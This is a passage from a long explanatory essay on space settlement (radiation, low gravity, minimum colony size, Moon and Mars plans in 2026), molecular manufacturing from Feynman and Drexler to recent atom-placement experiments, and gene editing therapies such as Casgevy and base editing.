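NASA's Curiosity rover measured a radiation dose of about 0.67 millisieverts a day on the surface of Mars, or 245 a year, around a hundred times the natural background on Earth. NASA limits its astronauts to 600 millisieverts over a career, so a settler living in the open would reach the limit in about two and a half years, not counting exposure during the flight. The dose on the Moon is about twice as high. A few metres of soil overhead would stop most of the radiation, so settlers could solve this problem if they were willing to live mostly underground.

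Low gravity is harder to counter. In weightlessness, astronauts can lose more than 1 per cent of the mineral density of their hip bones each month. The Moon has 17 per cent of the Earth's gravity and Mars has 38 per cent, and nobody knows whether either is enough to keep people healthy. Doctors have almost no data on gravity between zero and the Earth's level, because the Apollo visits were so short. Japanese researchers kept mice in a centrifuge on the space station at the Moon's level of gravity. The mice did not lose muscle, but their muscle fibres still changed type, as they do in weightlessness.

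A rotating ring with a radius of 224 metres, turning twice a minute, would give its occupants the same weight they have on Earth. This is one reason to prefer large orbital habitats, like those Gerard O'Neill designed, to colonies on the Moon or Mars, where gravity is weaker. The essay in The Space Review suggests that such colonies may be the less attractive option.

Pregnancy is the largest unknown. No mammal is known to have gone from conception to birth in space. In 1994 pregnant rats spent 11 days in orbit and gave birth after they landed, and their pups were at first worse than others at righting themselves. Japanese researchers later thawed mouse embryos on the station and grew them for four days, and they reached the normal early stage. These experiments don't show whether a child would develop a sound skeleton and heart in a third of the Earth's gravity, whether that child could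 live on Earth, or whether it could have healthy children of its own. A settlement would need answers to these questions, unlike an outpost, whose staff go home.

### From a hundred settlers to a million

Published estimates of the smallest viable settlement differ by a factor of about ten thousand, mostly because they count different things.

In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work that a group on Mars would need for air, food, energy, industry, building and child-rearing with the hours its members had available. Some of this work grows with the number of people, but some hardly grows at all, because twenty settlers can share an air system as easily as ten. A settlement therefore needs a minimum number of people to do the shared work, as an example with invented figures shows. If each settler can work 5,000 hours in a Martian year of 687 days, and spends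 2,000 of them on tasks that nobody can share, 3,000 hours remain for shared work. If the mine, the furnace and the air plant take 330,000 hours a year however many people live there, the settlement needs 330,000 ÷ 3,000 people, or 110.

Salotti also arrived at 110, which he called a rough estimate. He assumed that the settlers would have as few industries as possible. If the shared work in the example took ten times as long, perhaps because the settlers also had to replace their computers, the minimum would be 1,100. He also assumed that people could work for 31 per cent of their time, averaged over young and old, but his own allowances for sleep, meals and those unable to work would leave nearly 44 per cent, which would lower the minimum.

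Geneticists and others who worry about inbreeding have mostly studied starships, which raise the same problem. In 2018, Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of more than 6,000 years and found that 98 people could be enough if the crew followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of about 150 years, to keep the population as varied and healthy as those on Earth and to provide a reserve in case of disaster.

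Musk usually says that a self-sustaining city on Mars would need a million people and about a million tonnes of cargo. He arrives at the population by asking how many people could run every industry that a modern city needs, which is closer to a rule of thumb than a calculation. A million is a hundredth of Charles Stross's lowest estimate of the population needed to maintain present technology, so a city of that size would need either simpler technology or a great deal of automation. A hundred people might well be enough to sustain a population over generations, but they could not run a chip factory, and the machinery that makes air on Mars would need chips.

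### "A City on Mars" and its opponents

The biologist Kelly Weinersmith and her husband Zach, a cartoonist, began *A City on Mars* (2023) as enthusiasts for space settlement and finished it as sceptics. They argue that too little is known about reproduction and sealed ecosystems to attempt settlement soon, though they do not claim it is impossible. They also argue that Mars would be a poor refuge, since an Earth damaged by climate change or even nuclear war would still have air, water and soil.

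The Weinersmiths' less familiar arguments concern politics. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space but is vague about who may use what is there. The Moon's best sites, which have near-constant sunlight and lie close to craters that hold ice, are small and few. A race for them between nuclear powers could make war on Earth more likely, which would defeat the purpose of a refuge. The Weinersmiths also ask what rights a worker has when the employer controls the air supply. They favor spending decades on research and law before sending a large number of people at once.

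Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer and the best-known advocate of settling Mars, thinks people should go much sooner. In *The Case for Mars* (1996) he pointed out that the planet has carbon, nitrogen, water ice and iron, and that early expeditions could make their return fuel from its carbon dioxide. He also thinks that societies without a frontier stagnate. Advocates can fairly add that we can't learn on Earth how people fare in Martian gravity, and that a refuge is meant for disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, such as an engineered plague, which good soil would not protect against.

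The Weinersmiths have the stronger argument on timing, because animals in a centrifuge could test much of what is unknown before anyone risked a child. Their comparison between a ruined Earth and Mars is less decisive if a self-sufficient city away from Earth already exists when disaster strikes, but no such city is close to existing.

### Moon and Mars plans in late 2026

By the time four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, NASA had already changed its plans for later flights. According to Deal's *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (2026), Artemis III will stay in Earth orbit in 2027 to practise docking with the new landers, and Artemis IV will attempt a landing in 2028. SpaceX and Blue Origin are both building landers, and Boston 25 News reported in *SpaceX aims for first double catch of Starship* that NASA would choose between them a year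 before the landing.

NASA also wants a permanent base near the Moon's south pole by 2032, and in November it announced up to $10 billion in contracts to carry cargo there (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). It calls the base "humanity's first lunar outpost" (Baird, 2026, *Moon Base*), and the cargo plan is consistent with an outpost. FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?* (2026) lists 4 tonnes by 2029, another 60 by 2032 and 150 after that. The total, 214 tonnes over 81 launches, is about half the mass of the International Space Station. It is also about twice the mass of the self-copying lunar factory that NASA's team imagined in 1980, but this cargo is for supporting visitors and cannot copy itself.

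Musk's plans are much larger. In February he said that SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon before one on Mars, because the Moon would take less than ten years and Mars more than twenty (CNN's *Musk clips his Mars settlement ambition, aims for the moon instead* (2026)). He is right that the Moon allows faster trial and error. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days, but the planets line up for a flight to Mars only every 26 months, or four or five times a decade. In July he said he hoped to take tens of thousands of people to the Moon within ten years, but admitted that the number was outrageous when only about a dozen had ever been there (Folk's *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (2026)). Tesla's humanoid robots would build homes and extract water before people arrived, and self-sustaining cities on Mars would follow between 2045 and 2055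 (dpa-AFX's *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026)).

All of this depends on Starship, the giant rocket that SpaceX intends to make fully reusable. It first reached orbit in September 2026. In mid-November, the launch tower's arms caught the returning upper stage, but SpaceX lost the booster (Dinner, 2026, *Relive Starship's historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch*). To go beyond Earth orbit, a Starship must refuel from tankers in space, which SpaceX has not yet demonstrated. Analysts therefore expect the 2028 landing to slip, according to Cyprus Mail's *SpaceX to attempt first Starship spacecraft recovery on land in 15th flight* (2026). If each ship landed 100 tonnes on Mars, delivering Musk's million tonnes would take 10,000 landings, or more than a thousand per launch window for twenty years.

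### Canoes and colonies

People have settled remote places in very small numbers before. Polynesians reached New Zealand in about 1300 after crossing thousands of kilometres of open ocean, and estimates based on their descendants' DNA put the number of founding women between 70 and 190. They brought crops, dogs and rats, and found forests, fresh water, fish and large birds that people had never hunted. Salotti's figure of 110 settlers is therefore plausible for a place where the environment already provides air, water and food.

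Henderson Island, a raised coral reef in the South Pacific, is a closer match for Mars. The few dozen Polynesians who lived there lacked good stone and large trees, and imported what they needed from Pitcairn and Mangareva, hundreds of kilometres away. The trade ended in about 1500, apparently after Mangareva ran into troubles of its own. The islanders had air, rain and fish, but they could not survive without imports, and Henderson was empty when Europeans first saw it in 1606.

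European colonists in the Americas often depended on the people whose land they were taking. At Jamestown in Virginia, the English lived partly on maize that they bought or seized from the Powhatan. When the Powhatan besieged the fort in the winter of 1609, hundreds of colonists died and only about 60 were alive by spring. A colony on Mars would avoid the worst feature of European colonisation because there would be nobody to dispossess, but it would also have no local people to get food from.

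Antarctica, like space, has no local farmers to trade with, but people have lived there year-round since the 1940s. It has breathable air, normal gravity and most of the world's fresh water, as ice. Even so, no station there comes close to feeding itself, because flying and shipping food in is cheaper. Any outpost with a reliable supply line would have the same incentive to import its food.

### A new kind of place

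Leaving the biosphere is more plausibly a difference in kind than most of the powers advocates list. Farming and steam changed how people lived off the Earth's air, water and soil, but left them dependent on all three. A settlement that could survive after supplies from Earth stopped would remove that constraint, and so pass the strict form of the constraint test. It would also pass the permanence test more securely than farming, because no disaster on one world could undo it. Settlers would have to make their own air, which no society has ever had to do. They would also take crops and microbes along, so they could be said to copy the biosphere instead of leaving it, as Polynesians did when they carried taro from island to island, though the islands already had air.

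An outpost passes neither test, since it only extends the supply line from Earth. Even a settlement would fail the inventor test if people designed it, and it would surprise few people, since the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was describing greenhouses in orbit more than a century ago.

Settlement also doesn't need a singularity. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vernor Vinge (2007) made the case for settling space even if machine intelligence never arrives, though he still thought a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. Without one, he expected civilisation to go through repeated disasters and recoveries, and the worst disasters could kill everyone. People cannot learn from experience which dangers are fatal, because they have only one world to experiment on. He therefore called self-sufficient settlements off the Earth humanity's best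 hope for long-term survival. Hundreds of separate societies could also compare their histories by radio, much as doctors compare patients' lives to learn which habits are deadly.

He saw the main obstacle as the price of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, and he opposed any large programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut that price at least tenfold. Beyond orbit, he thought, feasible engines could make the inner solar system about as accessible as distant parts of the Earth were to Europeans in the eighteenth century. SpaceX's Falcon rockets have since cut the list price of reaching orbit to roughly $1,500 to $3,000 a kilogram, mostly through ordinary engineering. An essay in Reactor (2011) likewise argued that people could begin to spread beyond the solar system this century without a singularity, if industry first grew to an interplanetary scale.

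Greater intelligence would help with some obstacles far more than others. Chemists already knew that concrete absorbs carbon dioxide, so a more thorough designer could have foreseen what happened in Biosphere 2. Software with the skills of a million specialists could reduce the number of settlers needed, and robots could dig the shelters before anyone arrived. Better designs could make launches cheaper still.

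Greater intelligence would not change the gravity of Mars or the 26 months between flights. Reasoning alone is also unlikely to settle how a foetus grows at 38 per cent of Earth's gravity, because there are no observations of this. Experiments on mice could provide some within a year or two. For people, the important test is whether children born on Mars grow up and have healthy children themselves, which would take about half a century unless someone learns to alter settlers' bodies first. Machines could be sent without waiting for these results, so an intelligence explosion could lead to factories on other worlds decades before children could safely grow up there.

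## Control of matter

A settlement or factory on another world would need far fewer imports if a single machine could build any part out of local atoms. Kurzweil's table-top device is one proposed version of such a machine. Control over matter comes in degrees, and people have been gaining it since the first stone tools, more than three million years ago.

| Degree of control | Examples | What people choose | What they leave to nature |
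|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping a material | Stone tools, carving, the wiring pattern on a chip | The outline | What the material consists of |
| Changing its chemistry | Pottery, smelting, ammonia from air | Ingredients, heat and pressure | Which atom meets which |
| Designing a molecule | Nylon, many drugs, new proteins | Which atoms bond to which | Where each molecule ends up |
| Placing atoms one by one | 35 xenon atoms on nickel, 1989 | The position of each atom | Little, but only on a minute scale |
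| Making any physically possible object on demand | None | Everything that physics allows | Nothing |

Potters in China were firing clay about 20,000 years ago. The heat drives out water chemically bound in the clay, so a fired pot never turns back into mud. About 7,000 years ago, smelters learned to heat copper ore with charcoal, whose carbon removes the oxygen. Neither group knew about atoms. Fritz Haber showed in 1909 that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen at high pressure over a catalyst, and Carl Bosch's team opened the first ammonia plant in 1913. They knew exactly which molecule they wanted, but the Haber-Bosch process belongs to the same degree of control as firing and smelting, because nobody decides which nitrogen atom meets which hydrogen atom. Fertiliser made from the ammonia now helps feed about half of humanity.

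Wallace Carothers's team at DuPont went further with nylon in 1935. They chose small molecules whose ends would join, so they could design the chain's structure, though the chains still varied in length and tangled at random. Chip-making is mostly very precise shaping. Manufacturers can lay down films a few atoms thick, but their narrowest wires are roughly 10 nanometres across, or about 40 copper atoms.

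### From Feynman's lathes to Drexler's factory

The physicist Richard Feynman gave the classic account of placing individual atoms in a lecture in December 1959. He said that the principles of physics do not "speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom" (Feynman 1960, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*). He added "within reason" because nobody can keep atoms in a chemically unstable arrangement.

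Feynman suggested starting with remote-controlled mechanical hands a quarter of normal size, which would build hands and a lathe a quarter of that size, and so on. After six steps, the machines would be about 4,000 times smaller than ordinary ones. If every set of hands built ten of the next size down, there would then be a million sets. He calculated that a billion lathes on that scale would contain less than 2 per cent of the material in one normal lathe. He noted that engineers would have to improve the precision of the tools at every step, and that very small parts would stick together, so that a nut would not fall off its bolt. He also joked that by the time physicists could assemble molecules, chemists would know how to synthesise anything, and the physicists' method would be useless.

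Feynman offered $1,000 for a working motor no bigger than a sixty-fourth of an inch on any side, and another $1,000 for a page of text shrunk 25,000 times. According to The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, he paid the first prize within a year but did not pay the second until 1985. The motor's builder used tweezers and a microscope, and he only shaped the material.

Drexler turned the idea into a programme, proposing in 1981 that engineers design proteins to serve as the first molecular machines. His *Engines of Creation* (1986), as quoted by the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, described "assemblers" that could "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random in a liquid or gas, and similar sites on a molecule tend to react alike. In positional assembly, an assembler's arm would instead hold a reactive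 molecule against one chosen spot until a bond formed, then pull away, leaving a few atoms behind. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so a few could become trillions.

His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a desktop factory instead of a swarm. In the design, as summarised in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, small organic molecules enter at one end and pass through ten stages, in which ever larger machines join ever larger blocks. The factory weighs about a kilogram and makes a kilogram of product in about an hour. If it could make all its own parts, it could also copy itself in about an hour.

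The claimed output depends on enormous numbers of small, fast arms. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, one device placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so building it in an hour would take roughly 14 million billion such devices. Drexler's smallest assembler had about 20 million atoms, so that many would weigh less than six grams. The figures are therefore consistent, but it remains open whether arms could work accurately at that speed.

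### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley shared a Nobel prize in 1996 for discovering hollow, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. His interest in nanotechnology began when he read *Engines of Creation*, but in a 2001 article in *Scientific American* he argued that assemblers were impossible. His exchange of letters with Drexler appears in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

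Smalley called his first objection the "fat fingers" problem. A chemical reaction involves a group of neighbouring atoms, and a machine that controlled all of them would need a finger for each. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would not all fit. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the finger holding it and not come off. Drexler answered that his designs had no fingers. Like enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines), they moved whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Smalley replied that molecules have even more atoms to control, but he agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. Drexler had the better argument here, because enzymes carry out precise reactions without a finger for every atom.

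Smalley then argued that an assembler based on enzymes couldn't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium, because enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. His premise about water was too strong. Alexander Klibanov at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in nearly water-free solvents. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring reactants together, and chemical groups placed next to the reaction site would substitute for a solvent.

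Smalley's last and best objection was that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably this way. Drexler had said that anyone who got the wrong product should change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or choose another target. He relied on calculations suggesting that suitable reactions could run a million times a second with almost no errors. In 2003, neither man had experiments that could settle the question.

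Smalley also asked how an assembler would detect and correct its mistakes. Drexler replied that factories already handle faults with computers and redundant parts, but he granted that building such a system would take a long, coordinated engineering effort. Soon afterwards, The New Atlantis concluded that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. That conclusion was defensible, but nobody had demonstrated Drexler's proposal either.

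### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, but Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, only whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts arrange themselves through random motion, could be used in manufacturing. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council's report, went beyond that question and also considered more elaborate methods, including Drexler's.

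The committee found self-assembly feasible for materials and fairly simple devices, but not for very complex ones, because self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each joint between parts has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a product with 100 joints will almost always be assembled correctly, but one with 100,000 almost never will. Complex manufacturing therefore needs sorting, checking and repair, whether in a factory or a cell.

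The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but described devices nobody could yet build. It noted that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". It compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel, which proved right, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency such systems might reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

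The committee also estimated that ordinary chip-making would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the width of wires halved every five years. The latest factories then made wires 90 nanometres wide. The narrowest wires would now be about 6 nanometres wide if the industry had kept to that pace, but it has fallen somewhat behind.

### What living cells prove

Biology is the best evidence for Drexler's general idea. A ribosome joins amino acids in the order its instructions specify, adding up to about 20 a second in bacteria. A bacterium contains thousands of ribosomes and in good conditions can copy itself in about 20 minutes. Programmable machines that build exact molecular structures, including more of themselves, are therefore physically possible.

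Cells also show how restricted such machines can be. Ribosomes assemble chains from about 20 standard amino acids, which then fold by themselves. They make an error every few thousand amino acids, and cells survive partly by destroying faulty proteins and making new ones. Drexler's arms would work about 50,000 times faster than a ribosome, and he hoped for one error in a million billion operations. No organism makes steel, though some build hard materials in water, such as the glass shells of diatoms and the magnetic crystals in certain bacteria.

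Chemists have learned to use the cell's methods for their own designs. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology mixed a long strand of DNA from a virus with about 200 short strands. Each short strand pinned together two or more chosen parts of the long one, and as the mixture cooled, the DNA folded into shapes such as a smiling face about 100 nanometres wide. One drop held some 50 billion copies of a shape. Researchers have since used this method, called DNA origami, to make boxes and simple moving parts.

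David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature. Software trained on known proteins has greatly raised the success rate of such designs, and in 2025 his group reported new enzymes that carry out a reaction with several steps. Drexler proposed protein design as the starting point in 1981. But the designed molecules are still mostly soft and work in water, so Smalley's worry about materials applies to them.

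### Placing atoms in 2025 and 2026

Researchers place single atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose very sharp tip can both image a surface and push what lies on it. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used one to spell "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms, at about four degrees above absolute zero. The atoms only rested on the surface and would have drifted off if warmed.

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that used software to do most of this work. One program found carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, and another learned by trial and reward which voltage, current and speed moved them best. The system arranged 37 molecules in a pattern that made electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of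 carbon one atom thick. The arrangement took about 900 operations and more than 25 hours, according to Techno-Science's *This AI builds a material, molecule by molecule*. An operator had to step in when the tip changed shape. The headline of AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) slightly overstates the system's precision, since the tip moved whole molecules.

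In August 2026 the Israeli news site ynet reported on a larger-scale MIT experiment that rearranged about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal according to a plan (חייקלסון, 2026, *מדענים התקרבו ליכולת לסדר אטומים כרצונם*). Forty thousand chromium atoms would weigh only a few billionths of a billionth of a gram.

The experiments closest to Drexler's proposal come from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. They reversed the microscope's usual arrangement, so that tall molecules standing on a surface act as the tips and the building happens on a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top. An operator lowers the chip in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, then raises it, which breaks the pair away from its cage.

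Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, covered the silicon with hydrogen except where they wanted carbon. They placed a single pair of carbon atoms in 184 of 197 attempts, and completed their hardest step, lengthening one short carbon chain next to another, in 27 of 32. Their largest pattern had 18 carbon atoms. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, had less control on bare silicon, where the tool left its carbon pair behind in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. After they redesigned the tool, mainly by replacing one germanium atom with carbon, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

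These are the company's own preprints, but they answer part of Smalley's last objection. Mechanical pushing, with no liquid or enzyme, usually produced the intended reaction, and changing the conditions fixed the failures, as Drexler had said it would. Smalley's prediction of a very short list of reactions fits the results so far, since the company has shown only a few kinds, all in extreme cold.

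The error rate is also far too high for a machine. If each step succeeded 93 per cent of the time and nobody could undo mistakes, a sequence of nine steps would succeed about half the time, and a sequence of 100 about once in 1,400 attempts. Drexler's smallest assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

Speed is a bigger gap still. The table gives approximate rates at which different methods put atoms in place.

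| Method | Atoms per second |
|---|---|
| The Oak Ridge microscope | 0.0008, or one every 20 minutes |
| One ribosome | 300 |
| One of Drexler's arms, as calculated | 1 million |
| DNA origami folding in a single drop | 3 trillion |
| A large ammonia plant | 5 × 10^27 |

At Oak Ridge's rate, assembling a gram of carbon would take more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. The ammonia plant is fast because it treats every molecule alike, and DNA origami is fast because billions of copies fold at once. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025) identifies fabrication time and the need for skilled operators as the fundamental problem, and recommends automation. Software could remove many of the pauses, but a single tip would still be too slow to make a kilogram of any material.

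*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), a personal assessment by an enthusiast at Stanford, lists five milestones: any positional reaction, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. Rintamaki counted only the first as clearly achieved. The carbon chains from Ottawa are a small start on the second.

### Knowing a structure and knowing how to make it

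Most new materials will probably come from mixing and heating rather than from placing atoms. In 2023 Google DeepMind published predictions of about 380,000 stable crystals. The same year, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where software chose recipes and robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the results with X-rays. The team reported making 41 of 58 targeted new compounds in 17 days.

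Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and colleagues rechecked the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which two elements are randomly distributed over the same positions. The computer had predicted versions in which each element had its own positions, and the automatic analysis could not distinguish the two. Ceder's team conceded that people could analyse the samples better, but maintained that the A-Lab had demonstrated what automated synthesis could do. The critics seem to have been right about novelty, and a laboratory that cannot correctly identify its products has limited control over matter, however fast its robots work.

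The Ottawa experiments show the same difficulty on the scale of single bonds. When the chip pulls away, either the carbon's bond to the germanium in the tool or its bond to the silicon must break. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.200 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.139 for the silicon bond, so the silicon bond should have been slightly more likely to break. Instead, the germanium bond nearly always broke first. Better theory might have predicted this, but the team had to do the experiment to find out.

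There are too many possible molecules to search at random. A protein of 100 amino acids can have about 10^130 different sequences, and a laboratory that had tested a million a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10^24. Greater intelligence would help most in choosing what to try, as protein-design software already does. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch needed thousands of experiments to find a good ammonia catalyst, and a better theorist could have skipped many of them.

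### What no machine could make

Intelligence cannot remove the other limits on total control. A machine that rearranges atoms cannot turn one element into another, because the energies that hold a nucleus together are around a million times those of chemical bonds. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in 2025 that their collider had turned lead into only about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over four years. A machine building a phone would still need a supply of copper, lithium and gold, though it could do a great deal with carbon, which is common.

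Energy also limits control of matter. Extracting a kilogram of aluminium from its ore takes at least 6 kilowatt-hours, and good smelters use about 13. Perfect control would roughly halve the electricity used, but no technology could go below the minimum. Catalysts speed up reactions but don't change their equilibrium, which is why ammonia plants still need high pressure. A mechanical arm can force a reaction past equilibrium, but only by supplying the energy to do so.

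Fast manufacturing also gives off heat. If Drexler's factory wasted one electronvolt for each atom placed, it would release about 2 kilowatts while making a kilogram an hour, as much as a kettle. Making a kilogram a minute would release over 130 kilowatts from a box small enough to carry. Heat also makes atoms vibrate, which causes errors. Working at 4 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the Ottawa carbon experiments, would avoid much of this vibration, but removing one joule of heat at that temperature takes at least 74 joules of work.

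### Whether this is the next step or a break

Placing individual atoms is the next step in controlling matter, and in some ways a smaller one than it sounds. Chemists who make a drug already decide how every atom in it connects to the others, and they make it by the tonne. Total control of matter is physically impossible.

A general machine that made different products by following different instructions would be new. Computers brought this flexibility to calculation, which had previously needed a separate machine or a trained person for each kind of problem. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* similarly describes a singularity as the second half of the information revolution, extended to most physical work, with the world economy growing by 70 to 100 per cent a year. This would be an enormous change, but it would continue a revolution that has already begun.

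The argument for a break with past revolutions rests on a desktop factory that could make nearly everything, including copies of itself, from common elements. Such a machine would pass the strict form of the constraint test because it would undo much of the dependence that industrialisation created. It would not pass the inventor test, since Drexler planned for human engineers to build it, and it would surprise few people who had read Feynman.

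An early sign of such a machine would be a molecular tool that could make another tool. The Ottawa company's chemists still make their tools by ordinary synthesis, and each tool can deliver its pair of carbon atoms only once.

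## Control of the genome

Living cells already build more of their own tools, and people were influencing that process through breeding long before anyone had seen a cell. About 9,000 years ago, farmers in southern Mexico began sowing teosinte, a wild grass whose small ears hold about a dozen kernels, each in a hard case. Later farmers kept seed from the plants they liked best and eventually produced maize, which has hundreds of bare kernels on a cob that cannot scatter its own seed. Wolves became dogs at least 15,000 years ago, and a large mastiff can now weigh forty times as much as a chihuahua. The average American dairy cow gave about 2,100 kilograms of milk in 1944 and nearly 11,000 in 2023, and geneticists credit roughly half of the increase to breeding.

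Breeders could even produce forms that nobody had seen before. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began breeding maize only from the ears with the most oil. Over a century the oil content rose from about 5 per cent to around 20 per cent, far above anything in the original field. But each round of selection took a generation, and breeders could use only the variants that arose in a species or its close relatives. From the late 1920s they used radiation to cause more mutations, but they could not choose which ones. They also selected whole animals rather than individual genes. Holstein cows became less fertile as their milk yields rose, partly because some of the same genes affect both traits.

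Recombinant DNA let researchers move genes between species. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues gave bacteria new genes by cutting and joining DNA in a test tube. By 1978 bacteria were making human insulin, while people with diabetes had until then used insulin from pigs and cattle. In plants and animals, however, a new gene usually landed in a random place. CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned into an editing tool in 2012, lets researchers choose the place by using a short piece of RNA to lead a cutting protein to the matching stretch of DNA. Earlier tools could also do this, but they needed a new protein for each target. Kurzweil had expected people to master genetics in the 2010s, and the most useful tool for it did arrive in that decade.

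### Reading and predicting

Someone with complete control of a genome could read it, predict what any change would do, make the change, and write a new genome from scratch. These abilities have advanced at very different speeds.

Reading a genome is nearly a solved problem. The Human Genome Project, finished in 2003, took 13 years and cost nearly $3 billion. A laboratory can now read a person's 3.1 billion DNA letters for a few hundred dollars. In *Whole-genome risk prediction of common diseases in human preimplantation embryos*, Kumar, Im and colleagues (2022) inferred the genomes of 110 embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), with 97 to 99 per cent of the letters correct at the sites used to estimate disease risk. Several of the researchers worked for companies that sell genetic tests.

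Prediction lags far behind. In 2023 Google DeepMind released AlphaMissense, a model that scored all 71 million ways of swapping one amino acid for another in human proteins. It classed 89 per cent of them as either probably harmless or probably harmful, which is useful to a doctor who finds an unfamiliar mutation. The model does not predict which disease a person will get, or when. Only 1 or 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, and models are less reliable for the rest, much of which helps to switch genes on and off.

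Even perfect prediction from DNA would have limits, and complete control of the genome would not give complete control of the body. Identical twins share almost exactly the same genome, yet when one has schizophrenia, the other usually does not develop it. Phenylketonuria, which is caused by a fault in a single gene, normally damages a child's brain, but a strict diet from birth can prevent the damage.

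### Editing one patient's cells

Nearly all medical gene editing changes some of one patient's cells. The patient can still pass the original mutation to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

Sickle-cell disease comes from one wrong letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The US medicines regulator, the FDA (2023), approved its first CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, for patients aged 12 and over. The FDA (2026) has since extended its approval to children aged two and over, and Britain's regulator, the MHRA (2026), has extended its own to children aged five and over.

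To make Casgevy, technicians edit the patient's own blood stem cells so that they produce more fetal haemoglobin, which keeps red cells from bending into sickle shapes. The wrong DNA letter that causes sickle cell disease remains in place. Patients must also undergo a harsh preparatory treatment before they receive the edited cells. A treatment that corrects the letter itself is only in its first phase of trials, according to UCLA's *How a CRISPR sickle cell therapy moved from lab to clinical trial*. Nearly eight million people have the disease, but by the end of September 2025 only 39 patients with it or the related disorder beta thalassaemia had received Casgevy commercially, according to its co-developer CRISPR Therapeutics (2025).

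Base editing changes one letter of DNA without cutting both strands. BioSpace's *Beam preps FDA run for industry-first base-edited therapy* reports that 49 people had received a base-edited treatment for sickle-cell disease by October 2026. One of them died, probably because of the chemotherapy given before the edited cells.

The most impressive case so far is that of KJ Muldoon, who was born in Philadelphia in 2024 without a working version of a liver enzyme that clears ammonia from the blood. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, his doctors designed a base editor for his particular mutation, packed it in tiny particles of fat that travel to the liver, and gave him three doses between February and April 2025. NIH's *Infant with rare, incurable disease* (2025) reports that the process took six months from diagnosis to treatment. He could then eat more protein, but he still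 needed half as much medicine as before, and pharmaphorum's *World first as infant gets personalised CRISPR therapy* noted that only longer follow-up would show whether the benefit lasted.

The liver is one of the easiest organs for a gene editor to reach. Lidovky.cz's *Čínský průšvih s genovou terapií. Experimentální léčba stála šestiletou Mei život* describes a six-year-old girl in China who needed a correction in her brain. Doctors injected hundreds of trillions of modified viruses into her spinal canal to carry the editor to her brain, and she died, though not because of the edit itself. Her death shows that a correct edit is of little use without a safe way to deliver it.

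### Editing embryos

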